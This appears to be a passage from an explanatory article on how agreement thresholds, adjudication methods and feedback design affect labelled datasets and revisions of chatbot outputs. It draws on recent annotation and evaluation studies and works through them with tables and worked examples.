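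The filter also changed the comparison between models. It kept 17 of the 23 lines from a German-tuned version of Mixtral and only 9 from the untuned version. Steigerwald and Albrecht report that German tuning raised the share of Good ratings from 21% to 54%, but those figures come from different numbers of lines, written for partly different emails. They also report that filtering preserved the models' ranking.

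A benchmark of moral judgments also lost a larger share of its middle labels than of its extreme ones. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), two experts in social psychology read short accounts of harmful events and judged whether a person deserved no, low, medium or high responsibility or blame. The benchmark kept only the 86.8% of 8,800 questions on which they gave the same answer, dropping 1,161. Among the blame questions about invented scenarios, the number labelled "no" fell by 3% and "high" by 5%, while "low" fell by 14% and "medium" by 25%, from 733 to 550.

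The experts probably came close to agreeing on many of the dropped questions. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, was about 0.82 when every disagreement counted equally and about 0.94 when larger disagreements counted more. When the experts' answers differed, they must therefore mostly have been one step apart. "Low or medium" is an informative answer to a question about blame, but a benchmark that accepts only one label can't include it.

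### Uneven losses across subgroups

Yu and colleagues also checked how the filter changed the mix of questions. It removed 568 of 5,344 questions about invented scenarios (11%) and 593 of 3,456 about real stories from Reddit (17%), so the invented share of the benchmark rose from 60.7% to 62.5%. Among the questions about invented scenarios, it removed 9% of those on ordinary interactions between people and 15% of those on vicarious blame, in which one person may have to answer for what another did. Yu and colleagues point out that these shifts are small, but acknowledge that a similar overall mix does not restore the disagreements the filter excluded.

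Losses can be much more uneven. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is a multiple-choice benchmark built from real conversations. One task is to infer what a speaker believes, wants or feels from the dialogue. The other is to choose which of four continuations fits the speaker's state of mind, given only a description of it. Paid verifiers checked the items, and the Dawid-Skene model combined their answers. The first task kept 83.25% of its items and the second kept 54.3%.

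The 54.3% is an average of three rates, one for each source of conversations, and they were far apart:

| Source of conversations | Items checked | Items kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational interviewing | 400 | 136 (34%) | 40% | 26% |
| Emotional support | 300 | 203 (68%) | 30% | 39% |
| Persuading someone to donate | 300 | 184 (61%) | 30% | 35% |

Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, was the largest group among the checked items but the smallest among those kept. Retention over all 1,000 items was 52.3%, slightly below the average of the domains' rates, because the largest group also had the heaviest losses. A single accuracy score over the kept items therefore gives motivational interviewing much less weight than it had among the items checked.

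### Letting a model decide what to drop

A pipeline can also ask a separate judge to confirm each label, rather than rely on the raters' own agreement as in the cases so far. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) does this for a dataset that tests how well models evaluate AI agents. Each item is a pair of transcripts from a simulated customer-service agent. In one transcript, the agent was instructed to do better on some criterion, such as friendliness, and the label records which one. Two small LLM judges compare the transcripts without seeing the label, and the pair is kept only if both pick the labeled transcript.

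Chang and colleagues had human panels of three judge 150 pairs before filtering, so it is possible to see what each judge threw away.

| | Pairs | Label matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 150 | 110 (73.3%) |
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 14 (38.9%) |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 8 (80.0%) |
| Kept | 104 | 88 (84.6%) |

The first judge was useful. It removed 22 pairs with doubtful labels, though it also removed 14 whose labels people had endorsed. The second removed 2 doubtful pairs and 8 endorsed ones. Its rejects were nearly as good as the pairs it kept, so on this small sample it mostly wasted data. It took a human check of the rejected pairs to find this, because the retention rate and the final match rate would not have shown it.

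Agreement among the people barely changed, with alpha rising from 0.350 for all pairs to 0.383 for those kept. The judges had never seen the human votes, so their filtering would not automatically raise alpha. The small change suggests that they removed wrongly labelled pairs without removing many contested ones. The human majority is an unreliable standard, though, because the panels were unanimous on only 77 of the 150 pairs.

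Chang and colleagues gave every rejected item up to two more attempts with newly generated transcripts. This raised the share of planned items that ended up in the dataset from 68% to 89%. It also kept the three criteria almost equally represented in the final 1,000 pairs, although the judges passed friendliness items 70% of the time and clarity of communication items only 52% of the time.

As in any revision loop, each retry is another chance for a doubtful output to be accepted. In the human-checked sample, 16 of the 40 doubtful pairs passed both judges. At that rate, a task that produced only doubtful pairs would still get one accepted within three attempts 78% of the time. Retries supplied 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, and the human check covered only first attempts, so the 84.6% may be too high for the dataset as a whole.

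Filtering can also remove both the examples where a strong model disagrees with the label and those that a small model finds easy. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes training data for reward models, which score other models' answers. A strong reasoning model wrote an explanation and a score for each of 20,000 examples. The team dropped every example whose score differed from the existing label, which left about 14,000. It then dropped those that a small model answered correctly five times out of five, which left about 4,000. The first cut makes sense because an explanation for the wrong score is bad training material. But the 6,000 discarded examples could include wrong labels, questions too hard for the reasoning model and questions with two defensible answers, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. The second cut deliberately keeps the harder examples, so the label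 frequencies in the final dataset no longer describe the original pool.

A more direct test of a training-data filter is to train once with the filter and once without it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent-in-the-Loop* for an Airbnb system that suggests replies to customer-support staff. An LLM judge removed 14.3% of the training examples for the document-search models and 34.5% of those for the reply-writing model.

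| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.880 | 0.880 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Removing a third of the reply-writing model's examples did not measurably harm the model, which is decent evidence that those examples contributed little. Higher agreement among the remaining examples could not have shown this.

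### How much depends on the exact cut-off

*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that find faults in image datasets. It uses 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. Medical crowd workers judged whether each photograph was off-topic, whether it nearly duplicated another, and whether its diagnosis was clearly wrong. A statistical model turned their votes into a probability for each fault. Three dermatologists then reviewed 400 cases for each kind of fault, and the team set the thresholds at the probabilities where the experts began to find faults more often. The thresholds were 0.76 for off-topic images, 0.72 for near-duplicates and 0.77 for wrong diagnoses.

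The team then tested how much the thresholds depended on those three experts. It drew three experts at random from the same three 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the thresholds each time. In 21 of the 27 possible draws, one expert appears at least twice and so decides every majority vote. The test therefore mainly shows what would happen if a single dermatologist's view prevailed.

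The thresholds for off-topic images and near-duplicates stayed the same. The threshold for wrong diagnoses ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, and the number of images counted as misdiagnosed fell from about 6,500 to about 5,300 as it rose. The experts had agreed much less on wrong diagnoses (alpha of 0.42) than on near-duplicates (0.91). Whether around 1,200 images count as misdiagnosed therefore depends on whose judgment set the threshold.

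How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. The benchmark ranked fault-finding methods in the same order across the whole range of thresholds, so a researcher who wants to know which method is best can mostly ignore the problem. Someone reporting the share of wrong diagnoses should give a range, from about 32% to 39%, rather than only the 32% that the chosen threshold produces.

Gröger and colleagues also tried keeping only images with a minimum number of votes. For wrong diagnoses, requiring ten votes kept 39% of the images, and requiring fifteen kept 1%. The best method for finding wrong diagnoses scored 58.3% on all images, where 50% is chance. It scored 52.7% on images with at least ten votes and 31.7% on those with at least fifteen, falling from first place to last. The annotation platform had collected extra votes on images where workers disagreed, so a high minimum selected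 the most contested images. Before setting a minimum, a team needs to know why some items have more votes than others.

### Dropping raters instead of items

A team can also set a threshold for raters and discard everyone who falls below it. This removes each discarded rater's way of answering from every question they answered, rather than removing particular questions as an item threshold does.

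*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of British car adverts in which people linked phrases such as "heated seats" to entries in the manufacturer's list of features. The team had a Gemini model repeat all 5,440 linking decisions and compared each of 44 annotator identities with the model and, where possible, with other people. A rule fixed in advance would flag an annotator only if they did badly in both comparisons. But two people had worked on the same task in only 108 cases, so there was little to compare, and the rule flagged nobody.

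The team then removed two identities based only on their agreement with the model. One was a pilot session of 6 records with a kappa of 0.03, and the other had 24 records and a kappa of 0.23. Agreement between pairs of people was 0.64. The team replaced all 30 records with the model's answers.

The decision to abandon the rule is defensible because the team reviewed every affected record by hand, and the annotators had clearly misread the task. One record linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel, which is a mistake rather than a minority reading. Without that review, abandoning a rule because it caught no one would normally be a bad sign, and a kappa based on 6 records is close to worthless.

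Across the whole collection, agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693 after the change, and agreement among people stayed the same. The small rise is not independent evidence of better labels, because removing the raters who differ most from a model will raise agreement with that model whether they were careless or right. For a question with more room for judgment, the same procedure could remove a whole minority view. Reading a suspect rater's answers, as Ventirozos and colleagues did, is the best protection against that, and it takes little time when there are only 30 answers.

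### When filtering is defensible

There is good reason to drop disputed questions from a test scored by exact match, because each question needs a single correct answer. When two experts disagree, the team can choose one expert's answer, press them to agree, or leave the question out. Leaving it out at least avoids inventing a consensus, which is the reason Yu and colleagues give for their filter.

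Yadav and colleagues also argue that ordinary raters may disagree because a question is hard rather than ambiguous. They deliberately wrote wrong options that closely resembled the right one, and they regard the low retention rate as a sign of strict quality control. To check that the retained items had clear answers, they gave 20 of the motivational-interviewing items to a licensed counsellor, who got all 20 right.

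That result is encouraging but limited. A perfect score on 20 items is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 86%, and it covers only one of the three domains. A larger limitation is that the counsellor was not tested on the 264 motivational-interviewing items that the filter dropped. Those items may have been good questions that were too difficult for the verifiers, or they may have been unclear enough that specialists would also disagree on them. In the first case, the remedy is verifiers with more expertise. Giving specialists a mixture of kept and dropped items, without telling them which is which, would help distinguish these explanations.

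The defence therefore holds when each question has a single answer, when people qualified to judge find the kept items clear, and when users of the dataset limit their conclusions to items of that kind. A model's score on the blame benchmark is a fair measure of how often it matches two experts where those experts agree. It is no guide to how the model handles the questions on which they differed, and those came disproportionately from real people's stories. For a model that will moderate comments or advise people in a dispute, the missing cases may be the ones that matter most. (A team can still publish what it removed, which a later section covers.)

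Even when the defence holds, some contested items will pass a small panel by chance. Adding raters helps more than insisting on unanimity. In the 1,000-item example, requiring four out of five raters to agree would keep 782 clear items and 75 contested ones. Contested items would make up 9% of the dataset, compared with 7% under three-rater unanimity, but the dataset would contain 96 more clear items.

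### The table to make before choosing

Before choosing a threshold, a team should calculate how several candidates would change the size and makeup of its dataset. Yu and colleagues published before-and-after tables of this kind for their single rule. Comparing several rules takes little extra work, since the ratings already exist.

Suppose the 1,000 items are online comments that five raters have marked as insulting or not. Of these, 700 come from a general forum, and 40 of those are contested. The other 300 come from a gaming forum where friends trade mock insults, and 160 of those are contested. On each forum, a quarter of the clear comments and half of the contested ones are insulting.

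| Raters who must agree | Comments kept | Labelled insulting | From the gaming forum | General-forum comments kept | Gaming-forum comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 857 | 27% | 23% | 94% | 66% |
| 5 of 5 | 632 | 25% | 19% | 73% | 39% |

A team can fill in every column without knowing which comments are contested. Under the strictest rule, the dataset loses over 60% of its gaming comments, and insults appear less common than in the full collection. A model tested on the filtered dataset could handle mock insults badly with little effect on its score.

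The table should have one more column showing the results of a human check on a random sample of the comments that each stricter rule would remove. Going from three raters to four removes 18 clear comments and 125 contested ones, while going from four to five removes 163 clear comments and about 62 contested ones. In a sample of 50 comments from each group, reviewers would find about 6 clear ones in the first and 36 in the second, which is a strong reason to stop at four.

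## Telling errors from real disagreement before revising

A threshold selects outputs for revision, but it doesn't show why they scored badly. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about treating a child's fever, and three evaluators score the answer 2, 8 and 8 out of 10. The 2 could have five causes, and only some of them are reasons to change the answer.

### A sorting procedure

| Cause | What the low scorer might write | Sign that reveals it | What to do |
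|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the output | "The dose is ten times too high." | A reliable outside source contradicts the output | Revise the output |
| Evaluator's slip | "I misread milligrams as grams." | The evaluator withdraws the score on a second look | Have the output scored again |
| Unclear guideline | "It cites a paper that doesn't exist." | Evaluators agree on the facts but not on whether the fault counts, and the same dispute recurs | Rewrite the guideline and re-rate the items it affects |
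| Ambiguous item | "The dose depends on the child's age, which the question leaves out." | Evaluators' reasons answer different questions | Clarify or split the item |
| Differing standards | "This is too blunt for a worried parent." | Evaluators repeat their scores and stand by them after reading the others' reasons | Keep the disagreement |

The tests work best in order of cost:

1. Ask every evaluator for a one-sentence reason before anyone sees another score.
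2. Check factual claims in those reasons against an outside source. If the output is wrong, revise it, however the vote went.
3. Compare the remaining reasons with the guideline and the item. Rewrite the guideline if evaluators applied different rules, and clarify the item if they answered different questions.
4. Give the output to the same evaluators again some weeks later, without their earlier scores. A changed score suggests a slip, but it can also come from an ambiguous item.
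5. Show the evaluators each other's reasons anonymously. If they still stand by different scores, keep both.

The first three steps are also worth taking when all the scores are low, because a whole panel can misread the same guideline. The last two take weeks, so a team might run them on a sample and use the results to decide how to treat similar disputes.

Splitting an item into parts can remove a dispute without anyone changing their mind. Ryu and colleagues asked annotators whether criticisms of research papers were factually correct. The annotators disagreed on criticisms that mixed true and false premises because they weighed the premises differently. Scoring each premise separately raised agreement between models and human experts.

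### Asking for reasons and judging them later

The best test of this approach is the dataset of 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues reanalysed. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) let four annotators choose more than one label for a pair ("follows", "contradicts" or "neither") but required a reason for each label. The annotators gave 1,933 reasons. In a later anonymous review, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

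In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted that reason. A third wrote that $5 follows from the text, but all four later rejected this, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose "contradicts" because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected the reason, but two of the other three accepted it. Whether "contradicts" counts as an error therefore depends on whether the judge is the annotator who chose it or the majority of the others.

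The choice between these two standards makes a large difference:

| Labels kept | Labels per pair | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels with a reason that its author still accepts | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels with a reason that most peers accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Self-review removed 129 of 878 distinct labels, and plenty of disagreement remained. Peer review raised alpha further, but partly because its rule required a reading to convince two of the other three people, so a reading that convinced only one person couldn't pass. Self-review is therefore safer for minority readings.

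In 37.6% of the pairs, at least one annotator rejected a reason they had written themselves. That rate probably wouldn't hold for ordinary data, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their pairs from a collection of items chosen because annotators had previously disagreed on them. Annotators also reread their own reasons alongside everyone else's, so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake.

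People also differ in how readily they reject their own work. Chew and colleagues' estimates imply that a typical annotator does so about 7% of the time, and that annotators one standard deviation above or below that on their scale would do so 21% or 2% of the time. An evaluator who never withdraws a score may be careful or just stubborn, which is a good reason to use peer judgments and outside evidence as well.

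Models can help find suspicious labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, read the reasons and rank the labels by how likely they were to be errors. Of its top 100, 46 were errors, compared with 47 for the best ranking based on peers' judgments and about 15 for a random ranking. But deleting all 100 would also have removed 54 valid labels, at least 43 of them on pairs with more than one valid reading.

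### Repeating the task with the same person

Having an evaluator judge the same item again can separate a slip from a firm standard, but it is less useful for detecting ambiguity. Suppose a dissenting yes-or-no label is equally likely to come from a slip, a coin toss on an ambiguous item or a firm standard. Suppose also that the evaluator would repeat the label 5% of the time after a slip, 50% of the time after a coin toss and 95% of the time when applying a firm standard. If the evaluator gives the same label again, the probability of a firm standard rises from 33% to 63%, and the probability of a slip falls to 3%. If the label changes, the probability of a slip rises to 63%, and the probability of a firm standard falls to 3%. In both cases, the probability that the item is ambiguous stays at 33%.

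More repeats help, and a third matching label raises the probability that the evaluator has a firm standard to 78%. If an evaluator keeps switching labels, the item is probably ambiguous. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each change their label for the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" from one occasion to the next, and later cannot stand by either label. The remark could be sincere or sarcastic, so the remedy is to supply the conversation around it.

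A changed answer can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries matched fairly well, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels matched poorly, at 0.17 to 0.29. Inexperience can't explain the poor match in labels, because the expert had designed the scheme. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later than before, which doesn't look like random carelessness.

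Shvets treats the changes as legitimate variation in how a person reads a text. Vague categories are at least as plausible an explanation, since the scheme named the seven functions without defining them. In that case, the right fix would be to define the functions and label the myths again. The study had only one reader, so it can't show which explanation is right. Three language models repeated their labels more consistently, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, but their runs were close together in time, and a model can repeat a mistaken label as reliably as a sound one.

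### Separating items, people and pairs

When the same people review many of each other's labels, a team can estimate which causes are most common across the dataset. Chew and colleagues did this for the VariErr reviews with the following model:

*log-odds that a reviewer accepts a label = average + item effect + author effect + reviewer effect + pair effect*

The item effect is low for sentence pairs whose labels all reviewers often reject. The author effect is low for annotators whose labels others often reject, and the reviewer effect is low for strict reviewers. The pair effect measures whether a reviewer accepts a given author's labels more or less often than the other effects predict.

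The average acceptance rate was about 91%. For each effect, the last column below shows what the rate would be if that effect were one standard deviation below average.

| Effect | Standard deviation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.97 | 78% |
| Author | 0.13 | 89% |
| Reviewer | 1.08 | 76% |
| Pair | 0.48 | 86% |

The small author effect means that no annotator was much worse than the rest, so retraining or dropping one would have achieved little. Because the reviewer effect was large, one strict reviewer could reject many labels that the others would accept.

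Chew and colleagues argue that item effects should dominate when everyone is trying to measure a single truth, and that effects tied to people and author-reviewer pairs should dominate when people hold different but coherent views. They conclude that the second description fits this dataset better. The figures look more mixed, because the variance between items was almost as large as the variance between reviewers and four times the variance between pairs. In 4 of the 16 pairs, people reviewed their own labels, so the pair effect may partly reflect a tendency to approve of one's own reasoning.

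Even a strong pair effect wouldn't prove that both views are reasonable. Chew and colleagues point out that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words the sentences share, or because they learned from the same examples. The model is most useful for deciding where to spend effort. If item effects are largest, a team should clarify the items and improve its instructions. If evaluator and pair effects are largest, it should collect more information about its evaluators and keep their separate answers.

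### Errors that every reader missed

None of these tests will expose an error that no evaluator has noticed, so a team also needs to check some undisputed outputs against outside evidence. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of these answers, the prompt told the chatbot to insert a factual error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers then marked the sections of each answer that contained errors.

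At least two people read each of 1,741 sections with factual claims, and they agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.15. They disagreed on 402 sections and agreed on the other 1,339, but they reported an error in only 6 of those 1,339. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and assembled a pool of 834 doubtful sections, including some that only one person had read.

| Why the section was in the pool | Sections |
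|---|---|
| The first readers disagreed | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge reported an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| The first readers reported an error that the LLM judge missed | 8 |

Every section in the pool went to a medical expert, who relied on existing knowledge, and to a fact-checker, who had to search for published evidence. Some went to two experts or two fact-checkers.

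| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 692 (83%) | 596 (71%) |
| No error | 120 (14%) | 172 (21%) |
| The two reviewers disagreed | 22 (3%) | 66 (8%) |
| Sections with two reviewers | 114 | 203 |
| Agreement between the two | 81% | 67% |
| Alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

(Alpha is so low partly because few sections in the pool were free of errors.)

Agreement among the first readers was a poor sign of accuracy. The experts confirmed about 90% of the LLM judge's 592 reports of errors. Even if all the reports they rejected concerned the 389 sections that only the judge had flagged, more than 300 of those sections would still contain an error. Cecil and Freedman combined the experts' decisions with the first readers' unanimous verdicts to make an answer key. Measured against it, a single first reader had caught 21% of the errors and the judge had caught 71%. A team that used only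 the unanimous verdicts as its key would have concluded that the judge was usually wrong, because just 2% of the judge's reports would have counted as correct.

The study's design probably inflates the number of confirmed errors. After a first reading, the experts reported an error in 65% of their judgments. Those who had found no error, or who needed to do more research, then read the earlier comments and answered again, assuming the comments were correct. This raised the figure by 20 percentage points, so some of the confirmed errors depend on that assumption.

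The other problem is that the two groups had different guidelines. Cecil and Freedman told the first readers that they didn't need to verify references, but told the experts to count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Comments about citations appeared on 21% of the sections that the experts judged to be wrong. Some of those faults were outside the first readers' task, so the readers had not necessarily overlooked them. Still, in 35% of their judgments, before reading any comments, the experts found an error serious enough to mislead a patient, so the study's main finding holds despite both problems.

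Adjudication didn't produce a single set of correct answers either. Experts and fact-checkers agreed in 73% of comparisons, while in 18% only the expert reported an error and in 9% only the fact-checker did. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts drew on clinical experience that published sources don't capture. They also acknowledge that their design can't separate reviewers' mistakes from true disagreement. A later round in which reviewers judged their own and each other's reasons, as in VariErr, would have helped separate them.

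Sometimes the evidence itself is divided. One chatbot answer put the flu virus's survival on surfaces at up to 48 hours, but some reliable sources give 24 hours and others give longer. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines had a separate category for such claims. A reviser could improve the answer by giving the range and noting that sources differ, but shouldn't replace one disputed figure with another.

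Adjudicating an existing dataset can remove recorded errors from its answer key as well as add new ones. Cecil and Freedman also reviewed 124 sections from MedExpert, another collection of medical chatbot answers, on which their LLM judge disagreed with the published labels. Experts confirmed 51 of the 65 errors that only the judge had reported, but only 32 of the 59 that only the dataset had recorded. Some of these reversals may come from the experts' broader definition of an error, because they were not following MedExpert's original guidelines.

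### Evidence, discussion, a senior reviewer or an extra vote

Evidence settles factual disputes best, and looking something up may matter more than expertise. Among Cecil and Freedman's first readers, the medical professionals caught only 12% of the errors that the experts' review established, while the students caught 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, but the professionals did not. The groups read different sections, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a team should probably require a source even from experts.

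Discussion is more useful when one person has noticed something that the others overlooked. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers for two tasks, judging whether a product review was sarcastic and judging whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers with conflicting labels discussed them in groups of two or three over two rounds of text chat. Each then privately chose one of the labels or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved only if the whole group chose the same label.

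Discussion can improve accuracy, but the cause of a dispute affected whether groups could resolve it. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolution were almost 90% lower than if nobody did. The odds were about 77% lower when everyone blamed a vague definition or when everyone blamed contradictory evidence. But workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

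The type of task made no significant difference. Disputes about sarcasm were no less likely to end in agreement than disputes about where somebody had lived, even though the sarcasm task had no formal definition. A team therefore shouldn't assume that every dispute in a subjective task reflects differing standards.

Agreement after discussion doesn't always mean the answer is better. Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, which may mean that the others gave in to the most talkative person. Offering "irresolvable" as an answer, and collecting final answers privately as Schaekermann and colleagues did, should reduce the pressure to agree.

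*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure in which people discuss items whose uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement, then write a guideline for similar items. This is a good use of time when an unclear rule has caused many disputes. But when people's standards differ, the guideline turns one group's standard into a rule, and people will later agree partly because they are following that rule.

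A senior reviewer can end a dispute faster. Cecil and Freedman mention FELM, a factual-error dataset in which an adjudicator reviewed the first labels and a "super adjudicator" reviewed the adjudicator's work. This arrangement suits questions about what a guideline means, because someone has to decide them consistently. It is riskier for questions of fact or taste. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts gave different answers on 19% of the sections that both reviewed, so the final label on those sections would have depended on which expert the team hired. A team could estimate the size of this effect by sending a sample of cases to a second senior reviewer who hasn't seen the first reviewer's decisions.

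An extra vote is the easiest method, but it reveals the least about why evaluators disagree. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a model that scores how badly speech-recognition errors distort a speaker's meaning. To test it, they had two PhD students sort 120 transcript changes into three levels of severity. The students agreed on 108. For the other 12, Lu and colleagues used a language model's earlier label as the third vote. It matched one student's label five times and the other's seven times.

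The 12 disputed changes recurred across the test, so 62 of its 330 transcripts contained at least one of them. Lu and colleagues had also trained their scoring model on labels from language models, so using a language model to break the ties may have biased the test slightly in the scoring model's favour.

Seven of the 12 disputes were about whether a change affected only what a listener would understand or also what the listener would then do. The guideline seems to have left this boundary unclear. A better remedy would have been to add a few worked examples and have both students rate those cases again, which might have settled most of them. Any that remained would have been good candidates for keeping both labels.

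## Writing feedback and making the revision

A team that finds an error in an output has to explain it to whoever will fix it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to leave a flat early, and it answers, "You can leave after six months with one month's notice. Give notice in writing, and expect to pay rent until it runs out." The contract requires two months' notice, and an evaluator who spots the error gives the answer 4 out of 10.

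A reviser who sees only the 4 might blame the tone and write: "Good news! You can leave after six months. Just give one month's notice in writing, and keep paying rent until it runs out." The new version is friendlier, but a tenant who follows it will still owe an extra month's rent.

### What to tell the reviser

Useful feedback has four parts.

| Part | Feedback on the tenancy answer |
|---|---|
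| Where the fault is | "One month's notice", in the first sentence |
| Why it matters | The period is too short, so the tenant would owe more rent than expected |
| Evidence | The clause in the contract that requires two months' notice |
| What must stay the same | The six-month rule, the need for writing and the warning about rent |

With this feedback, the reviser can change "one month's" to "two months'" and leave everything else alone.

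A revision can introduce a new fault. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of language models that repair software, describes a bug that needed only one check, to confirm that enough data remained before the program read a status field. The model added six checks. One of them could skip a timestamp without removing it from the data, so the program would read part of the timestamp as the status. The tests still passed because none of them covered that case. Evaluators who look only for the original fault would miss a new one in the same way.

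Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the form of feedback matters. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert faults into four versions of each answer to 500 hard questions. One fault turned a command to delete inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the faulty answers with different amounts of help.

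| What the reviser received | Faults fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer | 86% | 49% |
| A statement that it was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| A description of the problem | 93% | 66% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

(The middle rows come from a smaller sample. On all the answers, Qwen3-8B fixed 43% of faults without feedback and 78% with an explanation.) Detailed feedback helped the weaker model much more, which could find fewer of the faults by itself.

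The experiment also exposed a problem with judging revisions by overall preference. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash removed the fault with feedback but not without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions of each answer and preferred the one without the fault only 55% of the time. The same judge had preferred the original answer to the faulty one at least 96% of the time when little else differed. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more style changes, which may have affected its choices. A pipeline should therefore check whether the reported fault is gone before asking for an overall score.

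### When evaluators want opposite changes

Suppose the tenant also asks whether to move out because of damp, and the chatbot answers, "The damp could affect your baby's breathing, so I'd give notice this week." Two evaluators each give this a 5. One wants the answer to urge the family to leave at once, and the other wants it to recommend waiting for repairs. A reviser who tries to please both might write, "Damp can be a concern, and the right choice depends on your situation." Both evaluators now give the answer a 7 because neither objects to anything in it, but the tenant no longer gets the warning about the baby or the advice to give notice.

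A better revision states what the decision depends on: "The damp could affect your baby's breathing. If your landlord can start repairs within days, staying may be reasonable. If not, I'd give notice this week." This version includes both evaluators' reasons and is more informative than the original. If the evaluators still disagree because they weigh health and cost differently, the team can keep two answers and record the reason for each. The team can also catch vague compromises by listing the claims and recommendations in the old and new versions and asking the reviser to justify each one that was removed.

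Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, reduced conflicts at an earlier stage. For each chatbot response, three to five annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful it was. The team passed on feedback only from the three whose overall verdicts were closest, because they had found that outliers in the early feedback tended to be mistaken. This filtering makes the editor's job easier, but someone should check factual complaints before discarding them.

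### Choosing a reviser

A different group of annotators edited the *HelpSteer3* responses. Wang and colleagues gave them only middling responses, because editors can't do much for a perfect one and have to rewrite a useless one entirely. At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while later edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors preferred deleting text because it takes less effort than writing it. They also had each editor summarise the changes and used a model to compare the summary with the feedback. Any team could easily copy this check, although editors can report changes they never made.

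Experts are worth paying for when the correct answer takes specialist knowledge. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models. Two experts independently repaired each flawed but fixable question. After a model-assisted consistency check, another expert review settled the final version. The team verified 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and published the remaining 689 as uncertain, with the reasons. Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The independent expert repairs are better evidence that the new answers are right than this increase is, because moving the answer key towards models' usual answers would also raise accuracy.

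Asking the original model to revise its own work is easy, but it rarely helps unless the model receives new information. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five language models answer questions and then review their answers, with the option to change them. On multiple-choice mathematics, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. In a second task, the people and models guessed a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. People's mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, but every model's error rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's went from 1.59 to 2.06.

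People had more room to improve on the film task, and Claude's first guesses were still better than the average person's second ones. The five models are also old, though Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two GPT-5 models. *RefineBench* (2025) likewise reports that most models gained little from five turns of revising their own answers to 1,000 problems, but improved significantly with guidance.

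Wang and colleagues separated the effect of feedback from the effect of editing. On difficult questions, one model's original answers scored 85.0. They scored 87.0 after revision by specially trained feedback and editing models, 84.6 when the original model criticised and edited its own answers, and 84.5 when a trained editor revised them without feedback. These differences are about as large as the margin of error, so they are only suggestive. On easier questions, the editor without feedback did best. When human raters compared answers from a larger version of the system, they preferred the revised answer on 16 questions and the original on 7, and saw no difference on 21. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

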